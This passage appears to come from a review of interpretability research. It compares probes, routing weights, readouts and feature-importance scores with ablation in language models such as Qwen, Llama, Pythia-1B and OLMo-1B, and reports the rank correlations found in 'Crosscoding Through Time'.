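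These measures and ablation capture different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. A probe tests whether a researcher can extract information, a routing weight describes how the model mixes its inputs, and a readout estimates which tokens an intermediate state favours. Ablation can miss a component's contribution when other components do the same job, and Javadov notes that this redundancy could explain the sources with no measurable effect.

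Sharma and colleagues found that deleting the decoded directions hardly affected accuracy, but separate interventions on the attention queries and keys suggested that the model does use the decoded information to determine where it attends. The deletion result therefore shows only that accuracy didn't depend on those directions at the place where they were deleted.

The disagreement matters when a researcher uses one of these measures instead of ablation, for example to decide which layers to delete. Comparing the measure with ablation on a sample of components can show whether it is a good enough substitute. Nepal and colleagues found that the grouping of token vectors changed most in layers 20 to 25 of Qwen and 13 to 18 of Llama, ranges that included the critical layers. But these ranges are too broad to identify the critical layers, and the result for mathematics came from a single long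 prompt.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found closer agreement for features (learned directions in a model's activations) in Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. It compared pairs of training snapshots and used ablation to measure in which snapshot each feature mattered more. A score based on the size of the feature's vector in each snapshot had average rank correlations of 0.787 and 0.843 with the ablation results in the two models. A score based on the feature's estimated effect on the task reached 0.945 and 0.952. The test covered only the ten features with the largest estimated effects on each task, so agreement may be weaker for less important features.
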